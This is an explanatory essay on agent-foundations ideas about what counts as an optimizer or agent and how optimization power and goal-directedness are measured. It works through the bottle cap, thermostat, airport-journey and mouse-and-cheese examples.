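# What makes a goal-pursuing system smart or dumb: optimization power, world models and cognitive levels

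## Goals, outcomes and optimizers: the basic ideas

In AI safety, optimization means any process that pushes the world towards some outcomes and away from others. It is a core concept of agent foundations, the branch of the field that studies mathematically what agents are. The research group Dovetail acknowledges in its wiki page *Optimization* that researchers in this branch do not agree on exactly what optimization is, either formally or intuitively. Much of the discussion goes back to two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a numerical measure of how strongly a process steers the world.

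The concept covers a wide range of systems. A thermostat set to 20°C steers a room towards that temperature by switching the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. Natural selection steers populations towards better replicators, because variants that leave more copies of their genes become more common. Over many generations, this process has produced eyes and wings. A chess engine, such as Stockfish or IBM's Deep Blue, steers the board towards positions where its side has won. A person planning a journey to the airport steers towards arriving before the flight leaves.

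In all four cases an observer can predict the result better than the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. To be confident of this, he must believe that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city. One reader replied that this is not mysterious, because a thermostat has the same property. We can predict the room's temperature without being able to predict when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

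Another reader objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom, by a path nobody can calculate, though gravity isn't intelligent. The usual answer is that the pinball's local steps alone determine where it ends up. *Optimization*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate took place, illustrates this with a ball on a mountainside. We can predict where the ball stops by following it from slope to slope until it sticks in a pit, because it will never take a detour around the pit to reach the bottom sooner. A chess engine does take detours, such as giving up its queen to win the game ten moves later, a sacrifice that makes sense only in light of the win.

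Most people would call the thermostat dumb, the traveller smart and the engine smart at one thing, and would hesitate over natural selection. *Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence on where such judgments come from. Participants rated the intelligence of agents searching a maze for a hidden goal. They gave credit for good results and for moves close to those of an ideal planner, and they still judged the planning when they could not see how the search ended. Applying this to thermostats is a stretch, but it would explain the hesitation over natural selection, which produces impressive results without planning.

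Yudkowsky has a different reason for calling evolution "stupid by human standards", which is that it uses so much time and material. When he wrote, human engineers could not build a butterfly, but they were catching up fast and using vastly less of both than an ecosystem of millions of species. The range of tasks matters too. An earlier version of LessWrong's *Optimization*, from December 2024, describes Deep Blue as very powerful in chess and almost powerless elsewhere, while humans and evolution work across many domains. The same entry concedes that it is not obvious what it would mean for evolution to play chess. The everyday ranking therefore treats the quality of the result, the presence of a plan, the resources used and the range of tasks as one thing, although a system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

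### Outcomes, orderings and utilities

An *outcome* is a state the world can end up in, and the *outcome space* is the set of all possible outcomes. Whoever builds the model chooses how finely to divide this space. For the chess engine, the outcomes could be every possible final position or just win, draw and loss.

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying by how much. For example, it may rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two standard conditions for such a ranking. Any two outcomes must be comparable, with ties allowed, and the ranking must be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Natural selection can violate transitivity, since one gene variant may beat a second, the second may beat a third,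 and the third may beat the first. Yudkowsky thinks a population is not optimizing anything while it goes through such a cycle.

A preference ordering can exist without anyone having those preferences. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* gives the example of a ball rolling down a hill. The ball's states move up an ordering that ranks lower positions higher, though no one in the system prefers them. The thermostat's ordering ranks temperatures by how close they are to 20°C, a target set on a dial, and the ordering for natural selection isn't written down anywhere.

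A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that the differences between the numbers show how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. Any three increasing numbers fit that ordering. To place Bangkok between the other two, we can offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam has 0 and Cardiff has 1. On a scale where Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok has 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, only changes the units, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

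The extra information in a utility function matters when results are uncertain. The researcher Alex Altair gave an example in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). Five outcomes, A, B, C, D and E, are ordered from worst to best, and the world is now at C. One action leads to B with probability 30% and to D with probability 70%. The other leads to A with probability 40% and to E with probability 60%. The ordering alone doesn't determine which action is better. With a utility function, we can compute each action's *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The three utility functions below all respect the same ordering.

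| Utilities of A, B, C, D, E | 30% B, 70% D | 40% A, 60% E | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | neither |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2.4 | 6.0 | the gamble on E |
| −10, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.4 | −1.6 | the gamble on D |

With evenly spaced utilities, the two gambles happen to tie. Making E a great prize favors one gamble, while making A a disaster favors the other. Doubling every number in the second row and adding 5 gives 9.8 against 17, which doesn't change the choice. Sometimes an ordering is enough to choose between gambles. For example, 30% C with 70% E beats 30% B with 70% D under any utility function that fits the ordering. But such cases are a minority, and a system that has to choose among risky actions in general needs something like utilities.

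### Baselines and bits

To judge how far a system is responsible for an outcome, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. The *baseline distribution* gives the probability of each outcome if the system were absent or did nothing purposeful. For the thermostat, it gives the probabilities of different room temperatures with the heating disconnected. Temperatures near 20°C would be very unlikely on a January night but much more likely on a mild day in May, so the thermostat makes much less difference in May even though it works just as well.

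Choosing the baseline takes judgment. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of a rocket carrying samples home from a distant planet. The baseline could spread the samples evenly over all the space between the two planets, or only over the places the rocket's fuel could take them. The more the baseline assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival is. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right baseline is the entire problem, because a baseline already implies which tasks are hard.

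Very small probabilities are unwieldy, so researchers measure improbability in *bits*, where each bit is one halving of probability. Ten heads in ten tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is ten halvings, or 10 bits. If an unheated room would be within a degree of 20°C on one winter evening in 32, a thermostat that gets it there has achieved a 5-bit outcome. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power is the probability of doing at least as well under the baseline, expressed in bits.

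### Optimizers, agents and a three-state world

An *optimizer*, in the broad sense, is anything that moves the world up some ordering of outcomes, whether or not it represents a goal. An *agent* is an optimizer that chooses its actions based on what they will bring about. Altair makes roughly this distinction in a comment on his *draft introduction to optimization*. He treats optimization as the weaker notion, which includes balls rolling into basins, and agents as one type of optimizer. He expects the really dangerous AIs to be agents. Dovetail uses "optimizer" more narrowly, only when one can trace the optimization to a particular region of the system, and otherwise uses "optimizing system".

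By these definitions, the chess engine and the traveller are agents, while natural selection is only an optimizer. Mutations arise and some of their carriers die, but nothing compares the futures that different mutations would lead to. The thermostat is also only an optimizer, because it compares the present temperature with the setting, not the result of heating with the result of not heating.

Altair ties the distinction to utility functions, which agents need to choose between gambles. Optimization as such needs only an ordering. One reader pointed out that a system can pick an action without ranking the gambles, for instance by mixing the options and drawing at random. Another suspected that having a utility function is a trivial property, which everything has under some description. Both objections weaken the case for using utilities as the test of agency. They are less of a problem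 for a definition based on how the system arrives at its actions, although that is harder to check from outside.

Altair points out a worse problem with the broad definition of an optimizer. Whatever a system did, one can afterwards choose an ordering that ranks each state it passed through above the previous one, and by that ordering the system optimized. Stricter definitions are meant to prevent this. One of them, from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), relies on attractors, which are states towards which a system evolves from many starting points.

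The standard model of an agent's world comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. The agent selects an action, the environment responds with a new situation, and the cycle repeats. A *controlled Markov process* is a precise version of this. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. The definition includes no rewards, so one can set the same agent many different goals in the same environment.

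The journey to the airport is a small example with three states (Home, Station and Airport) and two actions (going by rail and going by road).

| State | Action | Next: Home | Next: Station | Next: Airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | rail | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Home | road | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Station | rail | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Station | road | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Airport | rail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Airport | road | 1 | 0 | 0 |

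The road leads from Home straight to the airport, but half the time traffic forces the traveller back. The railway is more reliable but takes two steps, first to the station and then to the airport. This example meets the conditions Richens and colleagues require for their results: there are finitely many states, the probabilities do not change over time, the traveller can get from any state to any other, and there are at least two actions.

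A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, for example "always go by road". Suppose the traveller starts at Home and has to reach the airport within one step. Only the road can work, and it works half the time. With two steps, always going by road succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Starting by rail gets the traveller to the station with probability 0.9 and from there to the airport with probability 0.9, so this route succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the first rail step fails, the traveller is still at Home with one step left and should switch to the road, which adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The total is 0.86, so rail is the better first move when there are two steps. The best action at Home therefore depends on how many steps are left. A policy as Richens and colleagues define it can account for this because it chooses each action based on the goal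 and the whole history so far.

As a baseline, the traveller chooses between rail and road by tossing a coin at each step. The probability of reaching the airport within two steps this way is about 0.53, so arriving in time counts as slightly less than one bit of optimization, however cleverly the traveller planned.

That small figure is an early sign of the trouble with judging a system by its results. How much does a system optimize, and in what units should we measure it? What must the system know to do this? For example, must a traveller who succeeds 86% of the time, and does as well on other trips, represent the numbers in that table in some form? And do the differences of degree between the thermostat and the traveller, in bits or in knowledge, eventually become a difference of kind?

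## What counts as an optimizer

Before measuring how strongly a system optimizes, we need a way to tell whether it optimizes at all. One simple test, based on the idea of a baseline, is whether a goal is achieved much more fully than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued that this test fails, using a bottle cap and his own liver as counterexamples.

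### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan's argument about the cap runs as follows:

1. A system optimizes for a goal if the goal does much better than it would if the system were absent or behaved at random.
2. Water stays in a capped bottle much more reliably than in a bottle with a loose cap or none.
3. So the cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle.
4. But the cap doesn't optimize for anything. It is a rigid object that someone designed.

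Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other and nobody doubts step 2, so either the test or the intuition in step 4 must be rejected. Filan rejects the test. Someone who already calls a rolling ball an optimizer could keep the test and call the cap an optimizer too, but then almost anything that holds something else in place is an optimizer.

One repair is to require that an optimizer be easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism. This rules out the cap, which is easy to describe as a piece of plastic. Filan was uneasy about the repair because it would also rule out a clumsy optimizer whose mistakes anyone could predict from its source code. His liver example is meant to meet the new requirement anyway. The liver is complicated, Filan could not earn money without it, and it is hard to imagine how it could make him much richer by working differently. The baseline test therefore implies that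 his liver is optimizing his bank balance, though it seems far more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins and makes proteins.

One reader replied that both examples are products of real optimizers (human designers and natural selection), so perhaps the test identifies things produced by an optimizer. Filan answered that this also fails, because there would be no Holiday Inns without natural selection, but natural selection is not the product of something that optimizes for the number of Holiday Inns.

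The test can also miss real optimizers. Filan makes this point in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, adapting a thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. In a simple case of this kind, a second thermostat takes over if the first one fails. Removing the first thermostat would leave the room just as warm, so by the baseline test it optimizes nothing, even though it switches the heating on and off.

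Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to how a system works inside, so that one could check a program for optimization without running it. He worried that engineers might train a neural network that optimizes for a goal of its own without their realizing it. Some researchers do define optimizers by an internal search over options. The definitions below classify a system from the outside, by how it recovers from disturbance, how well a goal predicts its behavior, or how it would respond if its actions had different effects.

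### Systems that return to a target

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as a closed physical system that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, called the basin of attraction, to a smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. We choose both sets, and we draw the system's boundary to include both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. For example, if the system is a valley and a ball, the basin could be all configurations with the ball in the valley, and the target set those with the ball at the bottom. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a push that leaves the ball inside the valley only gives it a new starting point.

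Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves an estimate a small step down the slope of a function. The function is (x² − 2)², which is smallest when x² = 2. The program starts at 1, where the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 it moves to 1.004. It continues until it settles at about 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 halfway through, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program gradually returns to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

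But the basin is narrower than Flint suggests. If we overwrite the estimate with −1, the program heads for −1.414, the other number whose square is two. If we overwrite it with 0, where the slope is zero, the program stops immediately. If we overwrite it with 30, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate never settles. Flint does stress that every basin has limits, and he says that an optimizing system "dies" when something pushes it outside them.

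The definition allows for degrees. Flint measures *robustness* by how many ways we can disturb a system without changing where it ends up, and by how large those disturbances can be. The ball in the valley tolerates changes to its position and speed, but a barrier across the slope would stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system optimizes more strongly. The robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, because flipping one bit in its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Without the robot, no change that small would stop the ball.

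A tree does very well by this standard. It grows to full size from a seed or a sapling, and some trees grow back after being cut down. The tree also has no separate part that optimizes the rest. Even the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and changing it in a few cells would hardly affect the tree.

The bottle cap doesn't count as an optimizer because the target set, with all the water inside the bottle, is the same as the basin. A molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that optimizes, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. A person trying to make money is part of an optimizing system, and the liver is necessary to that system.

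Flint's readers raised several problems with this definition. One asked how small the target set has to be and who chooses the basin. For example, the basin could include all positions of the water molecules, inside and outside the bottle. A bottle with an ordinary cap would still not count as an optimizing system, but one with a cap that let molecules in and never out would, since every molecule in a sealed room would eventually end up in the bottle. The reader suggested requiring only that the basin be larger than the target, and judging the system by its behavior. That seems right, but the result still depends on which target and basin we choose. Flint says a satellite is not an optimizing system because it never returns to its old orbit after a push. But if the target is wreckage on the ground, atmospheric drag makes a satellite in low orbit an optimizing system much like the ball.

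Another difficulty is that some programs find an answer without making successive estimates. A program can compute the minimum of a quadratic function from a formula in one step, and if we overwrite the result, nothing corrects it. Computer scientists would still say that it solves an optimization problem. The best reply is probably to accept this. Flint says that a network that recognizes faces in a single pass is an AI system but not an optimizing system. His definition describes a kind of physical process and doesn't cover everything that people call optimization.

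The most serious complaint is that the definition leaves out what distinguishes agents from other optimizing systems. The reviewer quoted above argued that an agent can steer many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, and that this takes learning. Without that requirement, pandemics and runaway global warming count as "optimization risks" alongside AI, though they call for very different remedies. Flint agrees that agents are a narrower class and suggests *retargetability* as one sign of them, which is a useful hint but not a definition. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target. For example, changing a few memory cells is enough to retarget the robot, but the ball would need a new valley.

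In Altair's broader version, a system optimizes by moving up an ordering of states over time. This requires no target set, so nobody has to decide what counts as a small one. It also makes goals without an end point easier to handle. Flint notes that a person making money has no final target, since a higher balance is always possible. Dovetail chose such a general definition because a theorem with fewer assumptions applies to more real systems. However, while an ordering is enough to tell whether a trajectory goes up, telling which of two trajectories optimizes more strongly usually requires probabilities or utilities.

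### Behavior that a goal predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. We treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will act to satisfy its desires, given its beliefs. In the physical stance, we instead predict what it will do from its construction and the laws of physics.

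Orseau, McGill and Legg turned this into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal and the assumption that it usually takes one of the best actions for reaching that goal. An observer starts by treating device and agent as equally likely, then calculates how probable the observed behavior would be on each view, averaging over many possible rules and goals. If the behavior has probability *D* for a device and *A* for an agent, the probability that the system is an agent is *A* / (*A* + *D*).

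They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the four balloons. The table gives the improbability of each path in bits under each view. The view with fewer bits describes the path more compactly.

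| Behavior of the triangle | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | device, narrowly |

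The direct path is about 940 times more probable if we assume the goal is to reach the magenta balloon than it is under the device view. Even the slow route to the blue balloon counts as agency, because a device would be very unlikely to get there.

The result depends on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. Describing its path took 43.7 bits if the triangle was treated as an agent that can switch goals, 93.0 if it was treated as a device, and 132.9 if it was treated as an agent that must stick to one goal. The device description was therefore better unless the agent could switch goals. The agent description might also have scored better for the triangle that turns at walls if "avoid walls" had been among the candidate goals.

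Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's examples. The parabola of a falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than by assuming the stone wants to reach the ground, and the same is presumably true of the ball in the valley. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well by reacting to the position without looking ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" fits in one sentence, so there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it.

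Filan objects that, under definitions of this kind, a program stops being an optimizer for anyone who has its source code and enough computing power to predict it mechanically. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and can compute. Their account explains fairly well why we call things agents, but it's less satisfactory for judging whether a particular machine is dangerous, since that shouldn't depend on the observer.

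### Systems that would have acted differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections to judging agency by compression. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behavior is already too short for a goal to shorten it. Compression also depends only on what a system actually does, so it may not distinguish pursuing a goal from achieving a result by accident, as a rock does when it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe.

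"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese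 switches to the left. It would also switch if the ice became so slippery that it usually ended up on the side it didn't choose.

A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to changes in the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such comparisons into an algorithm that uses experimental results to label each variable as a decision, a utility or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under assumptions that include agents always responding optimally.

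The algorithm treats a human and a robot with the same utility as one agent, a case that breaks another of its assumptions. Its labels also depend on which variables the modeler includes. If the model omits what the agent wants, the algorithm labels the causes of that thing as the goal.

By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on whenever the room is too cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

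People disagree about whether gradient descent is an optimizer. Flint counts a computer running it as an optimizing system, and Filan calls the closely related gradient ascent an optimization algorithm because he can see that each step improves the objective a little. A skeptic can reply that a program following the slope of a function is no different in kind from a ball rolling down a hill, since both respond only to the local slope and can get stuck in the first low point they reach. The main difference is that a programmer can give the program a new target by rewriting one line.

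The counterfactual definition gives different answers depending on what we include in the system. Suppose someone reverses each update in the square-root program, so that it adds what it should subtract. The estimate then drifts away from 1.414 and the program doesn't correct for the change, much like the thermostat with the cooler. But if engineers use gradient descent to train a system by trial and error, then change the environment and train again, they get a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent. They generally don't count the finished policy, because it no longer changes. Much of the disagreement is about whether "gradient descent" refers to the update rule or to the whole training process.

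### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), written in part by two of Kenton's co-authors, returns to prediction, using it to measure how goal-directed a system is. The paper points out that the earlier algorithm requires someone to mark certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". As a result, the same mouse counts as an agent in a model with these marks but not in an equivalent model without them. The paper's own measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, needs no such labels.

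To compute it, we start from a utility function and imagine agents at every level of competence, from always failing to always succeeding. At each level, we take the most random policy that achieves that much utility, so as not to assume anything else about the agent. We then find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual behavior, and measure how much better its predictions are than assuming every action is equally likely.

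For example, suppose a mouse has two options, can see which one leads to the cheese, and chooses it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that option an 80% chance, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is no more likely to happen by accident than consistent success.

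The score stays the same if we rescale the utilities, and it is zero for random behavior and for anything the system can't influence. It is lower for goals that are easy to achieve by chance. In a small grid world, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was any of three squares, although the score rose slightly to 18.9 with four.

A system scores above zero only if some goal fits its behavior better than chance, but some choices of variables guarantee such a fit. For example, a system that always acts the same way in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards performing exactly those actions. This amounts to choosing an ordering after the fact. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by defining the goal over things other than the system's own actions, and they warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text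 it writes would tell us little. The score also describes behavior only in the circumstances where someone observed it. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if one different early move takes them to different parts of the environment.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure goal-directedness in language models. They treat a policy as goal-directed if it looks nearly optimal for a *sparse* reward, one given in only a few situations, so that earning it requires looking ahead. In small artificial worlds, their classifiers could tell optimized policies from random ones, partly because the optimized policies kept more options open and spent less time standing still. To create an analogue for language models, they fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from their error on one random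 word fragment per text, and others from their error on every fragment. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could separate the two kinds, even on a different set of math problems, and it placed models trained on ten fragments in between.

The experiment is weak evidence about goals. It shows that sparse training leaves a recognizable trace inside a model, but learning from one fragment per text is very different from pursuing a distant reward. Xu and Rivera also did not show that the sparsely trained models were any better at pursuing anything.

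### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the three definitions to the hard cases. Some verdicts are the researchers' own, while others, including the predictive and counterfactual verdicts on the liver and the tree, extend their reasoning.

| System | Physical: does it return to a target? | Predictive: does a goal describe it best? | Counterfactual: would it adapt to new effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
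| Ball in a valley | yes, weakly | no | no |
| Bottle cap | no | no | no |
| Liver, with respect to income | no answer for the liver alone | no | no |
| Tree | yes, strongly | depends on the observer | not by itself |
| Robot moving a ball | yes, strongly | yes | yes, if it can learn the new effects |
| Thermostat and heater | yes | borderline | not without its designers |
| AlphaGo's policy network, after training | yes, with the board and opponent | yes | no |

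All three definitions exclude the bottle cap and can accept the robot. The ball passes only the physical test. The tree recovers from damage better than the robot, but if its leaves stopped producing sugar, it would presumably go on growing them. Only natural selection, over many generations, would produce a different tree. "It grows towards the light" may be the best description available to someone who knows little botany, but a plant physiologist could describe the tree better in terms of hormones and cell growth.

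The disagreement over AlphaGo's network matters most for AI, because any model with fixed weights raises the same problem. "It tries to win at Go" is by far the shortest description of what the network does. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would still try to get more territory.

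## Optimization power measured in bits

We can ask how often AlphaGo's policy network would win if it placed its stones at random, whether or not the network counts as an optimizer. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power turns this kind of question into a number. Calculating it takes only an outcome, a preference ordering and a baseline distribution, without any knowledge of how the system works inside, so the measure applies to thermostats, trees and chess champions alike.

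### How to calculate it

To score an outcome *x*, we add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high as *x*, then take minus the base-two logarithm of the total:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as *x*)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 2/8 = 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the fourth best scores 1. The worst scores 0, because all eight outcomes are at least that good. A one-in-a-million result scores log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion result about 40. *Measuring Optimization Power* uses logarithms because most real achievements are far less likely than one in a trillion. Shuffling the letters of a book would take vastly more than a trillion attempts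 to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Someone who draws one of the eight outcomes at random scores 1.1 bits on average, so we can learn almost nothing from a low score on a single occasion. MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* rates an action instead of a result by averaging the score over all the action's possible outcomes. For the traveller with two steps to reach the airport, arriving scores 0.92 bits against the coin-tossing baseline and not arriving scores 0. The best plan succeeds 86% of the time, so it averages 0.86 × 0.92 = 0.79 bits. Tossing a coin at each step averages 0.49 bits.

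The score doesn't depend on the stakes. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If we consider both positions equally likely, forcing the switch into the right one is worth 1 bit, the same as making a coin land heads. A measure has to use utilities to reflect the stakes.

### What the number is for

The measure is meant to capture what a passenger knows when a friend drives him to the airport and he can predict the arrival but not the turns. *Meaning and Agency* (Demski, 2023) applies it by ranking outcomes by how soon the car arrives, with a driver who turns at random at every junction as the baseline. Suppose the trip has ten junctions with three options at each, and ten of the 59,049 possible sequences of turns reach the airport on time. A random driver then succeeds about once in 5,900 trips, so arriving on time is worth about 12.5 bits. The passenger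 who trusts his friend predicts that the trip will be one of those ten sequences. He would still predict an on-time arrival if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

Chess works the same way. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he is too weak a player to tell Garry Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster. His best guess at the next move would be the same for both players, but he believes Kasparov's game will probably end in a position that Kasparov has won.

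To make these predictions, we need to know a system's goal as well as its optimization power. According to *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, but two that are extremely good at steering will often steer to different places. Knowing that a driver can achieve 12-bit outcomes doesn't help us guess where the car will stop unless we also know where the driver wants to go.

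The number of bits also measures how surprising the outcome would be without an optimizer, so Yudkowsky treats a high number as strong evidence that there is one. But we often don't know what a suspected optimizer wants. If 30 coin tosses produce some jumbled sequence, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have achieved a 30-bit outcome. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should assume a goal only if it shortens our description of events. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 tosses takes about 30 bits, so assuming that a mind wanted it saves nothing. We need to infer the goal from part of the evidence and the power from another part, then predict the rest better than we could without them. Orseau and colleagues did this kind of calculation for their triangle. Even when assuming a goal shortens the description, a mechanical description may be shorter still. For example, if a coin always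 lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to.

### The choice of baseline

Most of the difficulties with the measure come from the baseline. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an example in which counting every outcome equally goes badly wrong. Suppose the list of outcomes includes one in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways. If we prefer the first, then whatever kept the laws of physics holding last night counts as an extremely powerful optimizer. Weighting the outcomes by their actual probabilities reduces its score to almost zero bits.

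Even with realistic probabilities, we must choose what to replace the system with. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests comparing the system with a reference agent, which could do nothing and let the environment run its default course. This works for a thermostat. But a chess engine that never moves loses every game on time, so under this baseline the probability of winning is zero and a win counts as infinitely many bits. The score is finite but very large if the reference agent plays random legal moves, and much smaller if it plays like an average club member.

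People tend to use their own abilities as the baseline without noticing. *Measuring Optimization Power* observes that a solution we see without effort seems likely to us, so we give little credit for it, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find it. In 2008 Yudkowsky used this to explain why people said that AI had made no progress. Programs did far better than random noise, but they did not yet match what any person would find obvious.

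Altair replies that optimization has meaning only relative to some expectation. Another commenter argued that any measure without an explicit baseline has a hidden one and only appears objective. This is probably right, but it means that a score is meaningless unless we also give its baseline, and that we can't compare scores with different baselines.

### Knowing how the system works

The researcher Garrett Baker raised a different worry in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If optimization is measured by how surprising the outcome is, then a system should count as less of an optimizer once we learn how it works. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to say that it doesn't optimize at all.

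Altair replied that the baseline describes what we would expect if there were no optimizer, whatever we actually expect to happen. A programmer who expects the algorithm to succeed can still calculate how unlikely that success would be without it. MacDermott gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. He thinks the room would be tidy without the robot with probability 1 in 2,048, so when the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits, even if he was certain the robot would succeed. If he becomes more confident that the room would otherwise have stayed messy and lowers the probability to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits.

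Baker's supporters still objected that the world goes only one way, so a comparison with a world that never happened depends on someone's imagination. MacDermott answered that we can run an experiment. We set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set the room up again and record what happens without the robot.

This answers the worry about the robot, but complete knowledge of the room causes the opposite problem. Someone who knew the exact position of every object would know that the room would not tidy itself, so the baseline probability would be zero and the robot's score infinite. To get a finite number, we have to average over many messy rooms or leave out some detail. The score therefore depends on how finely the baseline describes the room, but not on what anyone knows about the robot.

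### Finding the agent first

Demski, who works on agent foundations, thinks the baseline for the airport drive is artificial. The passenger doesn't know which turns the car will take, but he believes it will arrive in time anyway because he trusts the driver to correct for everything. Given his real beliefs, the probability of arriving is close to 1, so the drive scores almost zero bits. To get 12.5 bits, he has to forget that the driver is competent but remember everything else, including the street plan and how cars work.

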